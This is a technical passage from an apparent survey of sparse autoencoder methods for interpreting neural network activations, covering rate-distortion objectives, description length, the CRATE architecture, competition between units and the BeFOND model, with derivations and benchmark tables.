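Daubechies and colleagues also made a narrower finding that still holds, which is that the standard algorithms can fail on independent sources and succeed on dependent ones. Calhoun and colleagues accept this and describe it as already well known. So when FastICA or InfoMax finds meaningful components in a network's activations, this is not evidence that the underlying features are independent.

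## Rate terms: what a code costs in bits

Researchers use "rate" for two different quantities in training objectives. Training minimises the first, the number of bits needed to send a code. It maximises the second, the number of bits needed to describe a whole set of vectors to a given precision, because a large value means that the vectors are varied.

### Distortion plus rate

Sparse coding avoids the integral over all possible codes by using only the best one. A variational autoencoder, a network that models the probability of its inputs, instead has an encoder that returns a distribution over codes, $q(z \mid x)$. With a prior $p(z)$ and a decoder $p(x \mid z)$, Jensen's inequality gives

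$$-\log p(x) = -\log E_{q(z \mid x)}\!\left[\frac{p(x \mid z)\,p(z)}{q(z \mid x)}\right] \le E_{q(z \mid x)}\big[-\log p(x \mid z)\big] + D\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

The right-hand side is the variational free energy, which Vafaii and colleagues also minimise for codes made of on/off units. Its first term is the distortion, which for a Gaussian decoder with variance $\sigma^2$ is the squared reconstruction error divided by $2\sigma^2$, plus a constant. The second term is the rate. When the encoder always gives an input the same discrete code $z$, the rate is $-\log_2 p(z)$, the length of $z$ in bits under a coding scheme designed for the prior.

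Averaging the rate over the data shows what it penalises. Let $q(z)$ be the average of $q(z \mid x)$ over all inputs. Multiplying and dividing by $q(z)$ inside the logarithm splits the average in two, a step that *Disentangling by Factorising* (2018) sets out line by line:

$$E_x\Big[D\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)\Big] = I(x;z) + D\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

If the prior treats the units as independent, so that $p(z) = \prod_i p_i(z_i)$, the last term splits again. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, obtain

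$$\text{rate} = I(x;z) + TC(z) + \sum_i D\big(q(z_i)\,\|\,p_i(z_i)\big)$$

The last two terms, total correlation and each unit's mismatch with its assumed density, also appear in the ICA likelihood. InfoMax maximises the first term, but the rate objective penalises it.

The units $A$ and $B$ and Barlow's recoding of them into $X$ and $Y$ show how the terms add up, in bits:

| Code | Prior probability that each unit is on | Information | Total correlation | Mismatch | Rate |
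|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$, $B$ | 1/2, 1/2 | 1.811 | 0.189 | 0 | 2.000 |
| $A$, $B$ | 1/4, 1/4 | 1.811 | 0.189 | 0.415 | 2.415 |
| $X$, $Y$ | 1/2, 1/4 | 1.811 | 0 | 0 | 1.811 |

All three rows carry the same information, and the independent code is the cheapest, even though $Y$ means "exactly one of $A$ and $B$".

A more realistic code might have 16,384 on/off units, each on with probability 0.01, and a prior that matches those probabilities. Each unit contributes 0.081 bits, so the rate is about 1,324 bits per input, with 164 units active on average. The rate is the same whether or not the units are independent, because it equals $I(x;z) + TC(z)$, which for a deterministic on/off code is the sum of the units' separate entropies. If the units are dependent, with a total correlation of 200 bits, the code carries only 1,124 bits about the input.

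The pressure towards independence depends on both terms of the free energy. Minimising the rate alone would give a code that ignores the input and has zero rate. The distortion term makes the code carry information about the input, and the rate for a given amount of information is lowest when the units are independent and their frequencies match the prior.

This trade-off also determines which concepts get a unit, and rarer concepts must be stronger to get one. Suppose a concept is present with probability $p$ and strength $a$, independently of the others, and has a direction perpendicular to theirs. Leaving it out raises the distortion by $p(1-p)a^2/(2\sigma^2)$, while giving it an on/off unit adds $H(p)$ nats to the rate. For a concept present on half of the tokens, the unit reduces the distortion by more than it adds to the rate if $a^2$ exceeds about $5.5\sigma^2$. For Arabic script,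 which is present on 0.13% of tokens, $a^2$ must exceed about $15\sigma^2$.

The SAE penalties are simplified rates. If an on/off unit has a prior probability of 0.01 of being active, encoding it as active takes $\log_2 99 \approx 6.6$ more bits than encoding it as inactive, so the rate is a constant plus a multiple of L0. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) derives the L0 penalty the same way for units that also have magnitudes. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses the L1 norm as the rate. This corresponds to the Laplace prior of sparse coding, but it gives a number of bits only if the scale of the units and the precision are fixed.

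Chen and colleagues tested which part of the rate matters in image models. An earlier method multiplied the whole rate by a weight above 1, while theirs multiplied only the total correlation. They used synthetic shapes and faces with known factors such as position and rotation. They scored each factor by taking the two units with the most information about it and dividing the difference in information by the factor's entropy. Multiplying only the total correlation gave higher scores. At large weights, the earlier method also suppressed $I(x;z)$ so strongly that the units became less useful. However, the factors were sampled independently, so independence was the right assumption for the data.

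### The description length of an SAE

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, apply the minimum description length principle to SAEs: among SAEs that reconstruct equally well, choose the one that describes the activations in the fewest bits. A sender transmits the decoder once and then a code for each activation. With many activations the codes dominate the total. If $L_0$ of the $m$ units are active and each value takes $B$ bits, a code costs at most about

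$$L_0\,(B + \log_2 m)$$

where $\log_2 m$ bits identify each active unit. A wider SAE typically needs fewer active units but more bits to name each one, so the shortest description lies between the extremes.

Their example is GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI with 768-dimensional activations. A public SAE with 25,000 units, of which 65 are active, takes 1,405 bits per token at 7 bits per value. Sending the 768 coordinates at 7 bits each takes 5,376 bits. At the sparse extreme, a dictionary could have one unit for every possible sequence of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that its code would take 13,993 bits, but they multiply the 1,999 bits that identify the unit by 7. Their formula adds the 7 instead, which gives about 2,006 bits.

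The SAE still has the lowest figure, but it explains only 93% of the variance, and Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is slightly unfair. By rate-distortion theory, an ideal dense code with the same 7% error needs at most $768 \times \tfrac12\log_2(1/0.07) \approx 1{,}473$ bits per activation, and fewer if the coordinates are correlated. The SAE's figure is also an upper bound, since ignoring the order in which the sender names the 65 units saves about 302 bits. These numbers don't show whether the SAE compresses much better than an ideal dense code.

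Besides brevity, Ayonrinde and colleagues require independent additivity, meaning that the explanation of several active units together is roughly the sum of their separate explanations. A linear decoder satisfies this for reconstruction. It also rules out Barlow's code, even though that code needs few bits. If $A$ and $B$ have directions $v_A$ and $v_B$, then $X$ alone must decode to $v_A + v_B$ and $Y$ alone to $v_A$. $X$ and $Y$ together should decode to $v_B$, but a linear decoder gives the sum, $2v_A + v_B$.

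Minimising description length can also discourage feature splitting, in which a wider SAE replaces one unit with several narrower ones. Instead of units for $A$ and $B$, an SAE could have three units for "both", "only $A$" and "only $B$". This always lowers the average number of active units, here from 1 to 0.625. But the separate entropies add up to 2.04 bits instead of 2.00, so the original pair gives a slightly shorter code. Both codes carry 1.811 bits of information, so the difference in length is exactly the difference in total correlation. If the correlation between $A$ and $B$ rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the three-unit code takes 1.66 bits and becomes the shorter one. Minimising description length thus gives a combination its own unit if it occurs often enough, whether or not it is a concept of its own.

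A hierarchy raises a similar problem. Suppose "animal" is present on 2% of tokens and "bird" on half of those. Separate units for the two concepts take 0.222 bits per token, while units for "bird" and "other animal" take 0.1616. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose sending "bird" only when "animal" is on. This requires 0.1614 bits, barely less than the second code, but it keeps a unit for animals in general.

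Their experiment used images of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of different widths and sparsities to the same reconstruction error and computed the sum of the units' entropies, with values rounded to about 5 bits:

- Narrow SAEs with many active units learned small fragments of digits.
- Wide SAEs with few active units learned nearly whole digits, close to copies of training images.
- The SAE with the shortest description learned strokes that several digits share.

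The evidence for interpretability is a visual comparison of sampled units, and the data is much simpler than language. The result may not extend to language models, since Bricken and colleagues had less success when they tried a similar measure on one.

### Short codes with mixed meanings

A low rate can conflict directly with single meanings. Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, measure the rate as the average number of active units and study a model with perpendicular concept directions and fewer units than concepts. With three concepts and two units, both of which may be active, one option is a unit each for the second and third concepts. Another is to replace the second concept's unit with one for the first and second together. The mixed unit gives lower error exactly when

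$$P(\text{first and second}) > P(\text{second without first})$$

For mixing to reduce the error, the first concept has to be present on more than half of the inputs that contain the second. The two concepts don't have to be correlated, so it is enough for the first to be present on 60% of inputs, independently of the second. The model is highly simplified, and wide SAEs face less pressure to merge concepts. Still, the model shows that even perfect optimisation can produce mixed units.

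Mencattini and colleagues also prove that relaxing the limits on rate and distortion never raises the lowest achievable degree of polysemanticity. They tested nine common SAE measures against this result on the language model Gemma, and none clearly followed the predicted direction. Automated interpretability scores changed in the opposite direction in 89% of pairs of top-k SAEs. This is weaker evidence against those scores than it appears, because the theorem concerns the best SAE within each limit, and two trained SAEs need not follow the same order.

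A shorter description may also need a different kind of unit. Fel and colleagues group the directions of a code into blocks of $b$ and select whole blocks, so the sender names each block once instead of naming every direction in it. Choosing 16 of 8,192 blocks takes about 164 bits, while choosing 48 of 24,576 separate directions takes about 497. Their description length also counts the bits for the values, the remaining error and the dictionary. On activations of the image network DINOv3, blocks of two to four directions gave shorter descriptions than single directions at every width and sparsity tested. Even blocks of 16 directions used only about three on average. If this also holds for language models, some concepts may not correspond to a single direction.

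### The coding rate as a quantity to maximise

The second kind of rate measures a set of vectors. Yu, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Diverse and Discriminative Representations*, collect $n$ vectors of dimension $d$ as the columns of a matrix $Z$ and define the coding rate

$$R(Z) = \tfrac12 \log\det\!\left(I + \frac{d}{n\epsilon^2}\,ZZ^\top\right)$$

It estimates the bits per vector needed to encode the set with a squared error of $\epsilon^2$. If the vectors have mean zero, $ZZ^\top/n$ is their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, and the formula becomes

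$$R(Z) = \tfrac12\log\det\!\left(I + \frac{\Sigma}{\epsilon^2/d}\right)$$

This is the Gaussian InfoMax objective with noise variance $\epsilon^2/d$, the error allowed per coordinate. For two uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1 and $\epsilon^2 = 0.2$, $R$ is again 3.46 bits, slightly above the exact minimum of 3.32 bits for Gaussian vectors. Maximising $R$ spreads the vectors out in as many directions as possible. $R$ also grows with their length, so their scale must be fixed.

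Spreading out everything would not separate different kinds of input. Maximal coding rate reduction therefore subtracts the average rate within groups, such as the classes of a labelled dataset:

$$\Delta R = R(Z) - \sum_j \frac{n_j}{n}\,R(Z_j)$$

where group $j$ has the $n_j$ vectors in $Z_j$. This is a Gaussian version of the information that a vector carries about its group. Take two equally large groups of vectors of length 1 in the plane, again with $\epsilon^2 = 0.2$:

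| Arrangement | $R(Z)$ | Average rate within groups | $\Delta R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both groups along the same axis | 1.730 | 1.730 | 0 |
| Both groups spread over both axes | 2.585 | 2.585 | 0 |
| One axis for each group | 2.585 | 1.730 | 0.855 |

Yu and colleagues prove that, if $\epsilon$ is small enough, the groups occupy perpendicular subspaces at the optimum and each uses as many dimensions as it is allowed. The proof assumes that the groups' dimensions add up to at most $d$, which excludes superposition. In an image classification test with half of the training labels randomised, this objective led to 84.3% accuracy, compared with 60.4% for the standard loss.

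Like the decorrelation penalties, the two terms of $\Delta R$ do not determine individual units. For any rotation $Q$,

$$\det\!\big(I + c\,QZZ^\top Q^\top\big) = \det\!\big(Q(I + c\,ZZ^\top)Q^\top\big) = \det\!\big(I + c\,ZZ^\top\big)$$

so $R(Z)$, the rate of each group and $\Delta R$ all stay the same.

### CRATE

Yu, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction*, add a sparsity term for this reason. They maximise

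$$R(Z) - \sum_{k=1}^{K} R(U_k^\top Z) - \lambda \lVert Z \rVert_0$$

where each $U_k$ contains perpendicular axes for one of $K$ learned subspaces, and the middle term is the rate of the vectors projected onto them. In the last row of the table, each vector has one nonzero coordinate. Rotating the arrangement by 45 degrees gives each vector two, without changing any rate, so the L0 term selects the unrotated version.

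Even with the sparsity term, the objective may not determine every axis. The target distribution is a mixture of Gaussians, one for each subspace. If a subspace has several dimensions with equal variance, rotating the axes within it changes neither the rates nor the number of nonzero coordinates. The objective can then find the subspace but not particular directions inside it, as in ICA with several Gaussian sources.

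The architecture derived from this objective is CRATE. It is a variant of the transformer, the standard design for language models, whose layers alternate between attention, which combines information from different tokens, and a small network that processes each token separately. In CRATE, an attention step is meant to reduce the middle term, and a sparse coding step then reduces $\lambda\lVert Z\rVert_0 - R(Z)$. The second step approximates one iteration of a standard sparse coding algorithm:

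$$Z \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}\big(Z + \eta D^\top(Z - DZ) - \eta\lambda\big)$$

where $D$ is a learned dictionary and $\eta$ a step size. The network learns all the dictionaries and subspaces by training on an ordinary task such as classification.

The attention step does not do what its derivation intends. Hu, Zou and Xu (2024), in *An In-depth Investigation of Sparse Rate Reduction in Transformer-like Models*, trace the problem to an approximation. The rate is a sum of logarithms of eigenvalues $\mu \ge 1$, with the expansion

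$$\log \mu \approx (\mu - 1) - \tfrac12(\mu - 1)^2$$

The derivation drops the first term, and descending on the second alone makes the eigenvalues larger. In a 12-layer simulation with only attention steps, the rate rose at every layer. In complete CRATE image models before training, the value of the whole objective improved over roughly the first nine layers, but training made it worse at nearly every layer. Hu and colleagues found that the objective predicted how well different model variants generalised. However, a CRATE model's success on a task does not show that its layers optimise the objective.

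### Are CRATE's neurons easier to interpret?

Bai and Ma (2024), in *Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models*, trained CRATE language models with 1 to 12 layers on 100 to 160 billion tokens of text and compared them with GPT-2 models of the same depth and width. They widened the sparse coding step to four times the dimension of the activations, so it has as many neurons as the corresponding part of GPT-2. These neurons are part of the model itself, so they avoid the reconstruction error of an SAE.

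To score a neuron, one language model reads text excerpts with the neuron's activity and writes an explanation. Another predicts the activity from the explanation alone, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. Two versions of the test come from OpenAI. One mixes excerpts that activate the neuron strongly with random ones, and the other uses only random excerpts. The third, from Anthropic, uses much shorter excerpts and favours sparse neurons. The mean scores, apparently correlations multiplied by 100, were:

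| Layers | Top and random: CRATE / GPT-2 | Random only: CRATE / GPT-2 | Anthropic: CRATE / GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 / 8.8 | 4.8 / 8.9 | 10.1 / 14.2 |
| 2 | 8.05 / 4.2 | 6.95 / 1.95 | 11.35 / 10.2 |
| 3 | 9.1 / 3.57 | 8.43 / 1.37 | 11.23 / 9.2 |
| 6 | 7.96 / 5.4 | 6.36 / 3.14 | 10.4 / 8.52 |
| 12 | 6.8 / 6.34 | 5.12 / 2.67 | 8.88 / 8.65 |

CRATE scored higher at every depth except with one layer. Bai and Ma emphasise the 103% improvement on random excerpts with six layers. With 12 layers, the gains on the other two tests were only 7% and 3%. All the scores are low in absolute terms.

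CRATE was worse than GPT-2 at predicting the next token, which Bai and Ma think may be due to the sparse coding step. It also had fewer parameters at the largest size, 81 million compared with 124 million. Bai and Ma argue that neither difference explains the interpretability scores. A CRATE model halfway through training was both worse at prediction and less interpretable than the fully trained model, and the 12-layer CRATE scored higher than a 6-layer GPT-2 with the same number of parameters.

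On the Anthropic test, SAEs trained on GPT-2 models with up to three layers scored higher than CRATE's neurons, but they scored lower on the OpenAI tests. Training an SAE on CRATE raised its Anthropic score by 34.8 points, compared with 38.1 points for GPT-2. Bai and Ma take the smaller gain as a sign that CRATE's representation is already better. But CRATE's neurons probably still mix many features, because the SAE's gain on this test is far larger than CRATE's advantage over GPT-2, which is about two points at most.

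CRATE changes both the attention and the sparse coding step, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the coding rate from that of sparsity. Hu and colleagues' analysis casts doubt on the attention step as the explanation. More recent evidence also points to sparsity. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a language model that applies top-k selection to its neurons, and the main version scores 0.866 on automated interpretability. The scale differs from Bai and Ma's, so the scores are not comparable. In this model, moderately widening the layers can offset the loss in prediction quality from extreme sparsity.

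Work on CRATE has since focused largely on scale and efficiency. *Attention-Only White-Box Transformer via LeJEPA-Based Self-Supervised Pretraining* (2026) describes one version for large image tasks and another whose attention takes time proportional to the length of the input. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, a textbook by Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2026), derives a version of CRATE for text, where each token can use only the tokens before it. Bai and Ma had added that restriction without deriving it.

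## Competition between units

Total correlation and rate describe a code over a whole dataset, while competition between units takes place on each input. When one unit explains an input, it reduces the activity or the learning signal of other units. Competition can work in three ways. Selection keeps the highest-scoring units and sets the rest to zero. Softmax assignment divides each input among all the units, in shares that add up to 1. Explaining away subtracts from each unit's score whatever the other active units already account for.

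Suppose a dictionary has the directions $\phi_1 = (1, 0, 0)$, $\phi_2 = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and $\phi_3 = (0, 0, 1)$, and the input is $x = 2\phi_1 + 0.5\phi_3$. Let each unit's score be the projection of $x$ onto its direction. Unit 2 then gets a high score only because its direction overlaps with $\phi_1$:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True code | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score | 2 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
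| Selection (top-k, $k = 2$) | 2 | 1.6 | 0 |
| Softmax of the scores | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Explaining away | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |

In the last row, unit 1's activity of 2, multiplied by the overlap of 0.8, cancels unit 2's score exactly. With only three directions, a better linear encoder could also remove the overlap, but no linear encoder can do this for an overcomplete dictionary.

### Selection

A top-k encoder compares the scores without correcting them, so in the example it selects unit 2 when it should select unit 3. Selection also affects learning, because the reconstruction error sends no gradient through a unit that the encoder has set to zero. As calculated earlier, a fixed $k$ introduces only a small statistical dependence across the whole code.

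Matching pursuit, an older algorithm, combines selection with explaining away. It picks the direction that best matches the input, subtracts that direction's contribution, and picks the next direction by its match with the remainder. In the example it picks unit 1, is left with $(0, 0, 0.5)$, and then picks unit 3. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) built an SAE that encodes this way and compared it with four one-pass SAEs on images of handwritten digits. One-pass encoders are guaranteed to find the right units only if the dictionary directions overlap little, and the one-pass SAEs did learn dictionaries with less overlap than the matching-pursuit SAE. However, the units that the matching-pursuit SAE chose for any one image overlapped less than those the one-pass SAEs chose, and it reconstructed the images better at every sparsity level.

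Vafaii and colleagues cite an evaluation by Chanin on Gemma-2-2B, a Google language model with about 2 billion parameters. Matching-pursuit SAEs reconstructed the model's activations better than one-pass SAEs, but their units were worse at detecting concepts and training took much longer.

### Softmax assignment

Let $d_j$ be the distance of input $x$ from unit $j$, so that a smaller value means a better fit. The log-sum-exp loss for one input is

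$$L = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{m} \exp(-d_j)$$

with the natural logarithm. Write $S$ for the sum. Changing $d_j$ affects only one of its terms, so $\partial S/\partial d_j = -\exp(-d_j)$, and the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial d_j} = -\frac{1}{S}\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial d_j} = \frac{\exp(-d_j)}{\sum_k \exp(-d_k)} = r_j$$

The result, $r_j$, is the responsibility of unit $j$ for the input. For example, distances of 1, 2 and 4 give responsibilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. The identity holds no matter how the network computes the distances.

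Because responsibilities add up to 1, the units share a fixed amount of learning signal from each input. For two different units $j$ and $k$, $\partial r_j/\partial d_k = r_j r_k$, so when one unit moves closer to an input, every other unit's responsibility for that input falls.

The identity links the loss to expectation-maximisation (EM), the classical algorithm for fitting mixture models. Suppose $d_j = \tfrac12\lVert x - c_j\rVert^2$, where $c_j$ is the centre of unit $j$. The gradient with respect to $c_j$ is $r_j(c_j - x)$, and its average over the data is zero when

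$$c_j = \frac{E[r_j\,x]}{E[r_j]}$$

EM alternates between computing the responsibilities and moving each centre to the mean of the data weighted by those responsibilities. Gradient descent takes small steps towards the same mean, which is why Oursland calls it implicit EM.

For these squared distances, the loss is the negative log-likelihood of a mixture of Gaussians, up to a constant. For other distances, the loss may lack the normalising term that a likelihood needs. Without that term, a network can lower the loss by bringing every unit close to every input. Oursland adds variance and decorrelation penalties to prevent this.

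### Sums and products of likelihoods

A mixture likelihood is a sum over units, while the ICA likelihood is a product. If $d_i = -\log p_i(u_i)$ measures how poorly the value of ICA unit $i$ fits its assumed density, the negative log-likelihood of one input is

$$\sum_{i} d_i - \log|\det W|$$

The derivative with respect to every $d_i$ is 1, regardless of the input or the other units, so ICA units do not compete for inputs. Only the determinant, which does not depend on the input, keeps the units different from one another.

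The mixture's log-sum-exp loss always lies between $\min_j d_j - \log m$ and $\min_j d_j$, so it depends mostly on the closest unit. The ICA loss sums the distances of all units, so it is low only when every unit fits the input. If one unit has distance 0 and another has distance 10, the mixture loss is almost exactly 0, while the ICA loss is 10. An ICA unit with a Laplace density fits best when its value is zero, so most units fit most inputs by staying inactive.

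This difference affects what the units represent. Suppose each input combines one of three colours with one of three shapes, and $x$ is the sum of a colour direction and a shape direction. The six directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and all nine combinations are equally common. An additive code needs $3 + 3 = 6$ units, two of which are active on each input. A mixture whose units are points in activation space needs a prototype for each combination, or $3 \times 3 = 9$ units. With only six prototypes, the mean squared error is at least 1/3, which is a quarter of the total variance. The gap in the number of units grows quickly with more attributes. For three attributes with ten values each, an additive code needs 30 units and a mixture needs 1,000.

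The additive units in this example are not all independent, because exactly one colour unit is active on each input. Only the colour and the shape are independent of each other.

Mixture units become prototypes because each has to account for a whole input alone, but this depends on how the model measures distance. A unit that measures distance along a single direction, as Oursland's do, can be at distance zero from every red input, whatever the input's shape. Three such colour units would fit all nine combinations of three colours and three shapes, and representing shape as well would then do little to reduce the log-sum-exp loss.

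### Explaining away

With an additive code, several units can be active together, and their contributions can overlap. Suppose

$$x = \phi_1 z_1 + \phi_2 z_2 + \varepsilon$$

where $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent on/off sources with probabilities $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and the noise $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian with variance 1 in each coordinate. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a code given the input is proportional to its prior probability times $\exp(-\tfrac12\lVert x - \phi_1 z_1 - \phi_2 z_2\rVert^2)$. Expanding the square, and using $z_i^2 = z_i$, gives

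$$p(z_1, z_2 \mid x) \propto \exp\!\big(a_1 z_1 + a_2 z_2 - \phi_1^\top\phi_2\, z_1 z_2\big), \qquad a_i = \log\frac{\pi_i}{1-\pi_i} + \phi_i^\top x - \tfrac12\lVert\phi_i\rVert^2$$

Without the last term in the exponent, the expression would split into one factor for each source, and the sources would stay independent. With it, the logarithm of their odds ratio is exactly

$$\log\frac{p(1,1 \mid x)\;p(0,0 \mid x)}{p(1,0 \mid x)\;p(0,1 \mid x)} = -\phi_1^\top\phi_2$$

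Two sources whose directions overlap positively are negatively dependent given the input, and the strength of this dependence is the same for every input.

Vafaii and colleagues illustrate this with a wet lawn. Rain and a sprinkler each have a prior probability of 0.1. Rain wets both the lawn and the roof, with direction $(2, 3)$, while the sprinkler wets only the lawn, with direction $(2, 0)$. The noise has a standard deviation of 1.05. Suppose the lawn's wetness is 2 and the roof's is 1.5. That roof reading is equally likely with and without rain, and each cause has a probability of 0.29. The probability of both together is only 0.005, compared with 0.085 if they were independent. If the lawn's wetness is still 2 but the roof's is 3, the probability of rain rises to 0.96 and that of the sprinkler falls to 0.03, although the sprinkler has no effect on the roof.

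This dependence exists only given the input. If the model is correct, averaging $p(z \mid x)$ over all inputs gives the prior $p(z)$, in which the sources are independent. So the units may still need to compete on each input even when the model assumes independent sources.

### The inhibition term in BeFOND

BeFOND, a model by Vafaii and colleagues, builds this competition into an SAE without an encoder. For each input, it searches for the probability $r_i$ that each unit $i$ is on. Unlike responsibilities, these probabilities need not add up to 1. The matrix $\Phi$ is the dictionary, and $\Sigma$ is now the diagonal covariance of the noise.

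BeFOND minimises the variational free energy, the sum of distortion and rate from the previous section. The inhibition comes from the distortion. Let $G = \Phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Phi$, whose entries measure the overlap between directions. BeFOND treats the units as independent given the input, so the expected distortion is, up to a constant,

$$-\,r^\top\Phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}x + \tfrac12\sum_i G_{ii}\,r_i + \tfrac12\sum_{i\neq j} G_{ij}\,r_i r_j$$

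Differentiating with respect to $r_i$ and reversing the sign gives the direction that reduces the distortion:

$$\phi_i^\top\Sigma^{-1}x - \tfrac12 G_{ii} - \sum_{j\neq i} G_{ij}\,r_j$$

The last sum is the lateral inhibition, which reduces each unit's drive in proportion to how probable the other units are and how much their directions overlap with its own. If two directions are partly opposed, $G_{ij}$ is negative and the units excite each other.

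BeFOND updates the log-odds $u_i$ of each probability. Ordinary gradient descent would multiply the expression above by $r_i(1 - r_i)$, which is close to zero for a unit that is probably off. BeFOND uses the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the distribution, and this cancels the factor. In vector form, including the rate,

$$\dot u = \Phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}x - \Phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Phi\, r - \tfrac12\,\mathrm{diag}(G)\odot(1 - 2r) - \beta(u - u_0)$$

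where $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry, $u_0$ contains the prior log-odds and $\beta$ is the weight of the rate. The inhibition term $-\Phi^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Phi r$ also makes each unit inhibit itself, but the third term cancels that part.

In the example with the wet roof, the evidence from the lawn alone would give the sprinkler a probability of 0.41. The overlap $G_{12}$ is 3.63 and rain's probability in BeFOND settles at 0.97, so inhibition lowers the sprinkler's log-odds by about 3.5. This reduces its probability to 0.02, close to the exact value of 0.03.

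These figures are for a fixed prior. In practice, BeFOND replaces the prior with its latest estimate after each step, so it counts the evidence from the same input repeatedly. The resulting values are useful for deciding which units are on, but they are not ordinary posterior probabilities.

The natural gradient also changes how fast each part of the dictionary learns. With ordinary gradient descent, a unit's learning signal is proportional to how often the unit is active. If one unit is active on half of the tokens and another on 0.13%, as in the Arabic script example, the slowest part of the dictionary takes at least 385 times as long to learn as the fastest. Vafaii and colleagues prove that the natural gradient makes all parts learn equally fast if the codes stay fixed and the prior matches their average activity and co-activity.

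### Why one layer is not enough

As noted earlier, a one-layer encoder, which computes each unit as $f(w^\top x + b)$ for some function $f$ of one number, generally cannot give the exact probability that a source is on. The two-source model shows why. Summing over the two states of source 2 gives the log-odds of source 1:

$$\ell(x) = a_1 + \log\frac{1 + e^{a_2 - g}}{1 + e^{a_2}}, \qquad g = \phi_1^\top\phi_2$$

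Since $a_1$ and $a_2$ depend on $x$ through $\phi_1^\top x$ and $\phi_2^\top x$, the gradient is

$$\nabla \ell(x) = \phi_1 + \big[\sigma(a_2 - g) - \sigma(a_2)\big]\,\phi_2$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If $g$ is not zero, the bracket changes with the input. If the two directions are also not parallel, the gradient itself changes direction. But $f(w^\top x + b)$ stays constant whenever $x$ moves perpendicular to $w$, so its gradient, and that of its log-odds, can only point along $w$. No choice of $w$, $b$ and $f$ can therefore match the exact probability for every input.

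For larger dictionaries, Vafaii and colleagues consider inputs so extreme that most of the other sources are almost certainly on or off. The few sources that remain uncertain still turn the gradient away from any fixed direction. The proof covers ReLU, JumpReLU and fixed-threshold BatchTopK encoders, but not top-k encoders, where whether a unit is active depends on the scores of all the other units. It generalises a theorem from *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) calls the resulting loss of accuracy the amortisation gap.

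The theorem shows that the gap exists but not that it is large. In the rain example, the best one-layer encoder diverges from the exact posterior by 0.022 nats on average, and BeFOND by 0.009. BeFOND is also inexact because it treats the units as independent given the input. Vafaii and colleagues prove that BeFOND with a fixed prior eventually beats every one-layer encoder if the interactions are weak enough. If all directions have the same length, the interactions are weak enough when that length is less than two standard deviations of the noise. With stronger interactions, the search can have several local optima and the guarantee no longer applies.

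### Tests with increasing superposition

To test the role of inhibition, Vafaii and colleagues used synthetic data with 16,384 known features and models with 4,096 units. They increased superposition by reducing the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256. The recovery score measures how well the learned directions match the true ones, with 1 as a perfect match. The table gives averages over three runs:

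| Model | $d = 1{,}536$ | $d = 768$ | $d = 384$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeFOND | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| JumpReLU SAE | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Matching-pursuit SAE | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Iterative inference, standard dictionary learning | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| ReLU SAE with L1 penalty | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

At 256 dimensions, BatchTopK fell to 0.49. In a separate ablation at this size, BeFOND scored 0.28 without interactions between units and 0.69 with suppressive ones. Keeping only excitatory interactions also gave 0.28 and turned on nearly all 4,096 units. These ablations used one run per setting, but the difference is large.

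Inhibition does not fully explain the results. The L1 SAE has a one-layer encoder, yet its score fell only from 0.60 to 0.58 over the full range. The fourth model in the table also infers each code iteratively, but it trains its dictionary with Adam, a standard optimiser. At 256 dimensions its score dropped to 0.47, and about 1,650 of its units never became active.

Inactive units also account for much of BeFOND's advantage in a larger test, with 16,384 units for the 16,384 features. BeFOND scored 0.90 and a JumpReLU SAE scored 0.48, but about half of the SAE's units were never active. A modified version that revives such units, with retuned sparsity, scored 0.86. BeFOND's lead was clearer in detecting the rarest quarter of the features, where its F1 score (which combines misses and false alarms) was 0.95, compared with 0.85 for the best modified SAE.

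### Results on Gemma-2-2B

Vafaii and colleagues also trained BeFOND on 50 million tokens of activations from the middle of Gemma-2-2B and compared it with BatchTopK SAEs trained on the same number of tokens. They used Gemma Scope, Google's public SAE collection for Gemma 2, as a reference. Its SAEs were trained on 4 billion tokens at the smallest width and 8 billion at the others.

The first test measures how accurately a single unit can detect a concept, averaged over 113 classification tasks. The second, RAVEL, measures whether an intervention on the units can change one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, without changing its other attributes. For Gemma Scope, the table gives the best result at each width:

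| Units | Concept detection: BeFOND / BatchTopK / Gemma Scope | RAVEL: BeFOND / BatchTopK / Gemma Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.771 / 0.767 / 0.773 | 0.786 / 0.729 / 0.749 |
| 65,536 | 0.776 / 0.770 / 0.779 | 0.814 / 0.745 / 0.749 |
| 131,072 | 0.785 / 0.773 / 0.781 | 0.816 / 0.751 / 0.749 |
| 524,288 | 0.789 / 0.773 / 0.774 | 0.827 / 0.748 / 0.756 |

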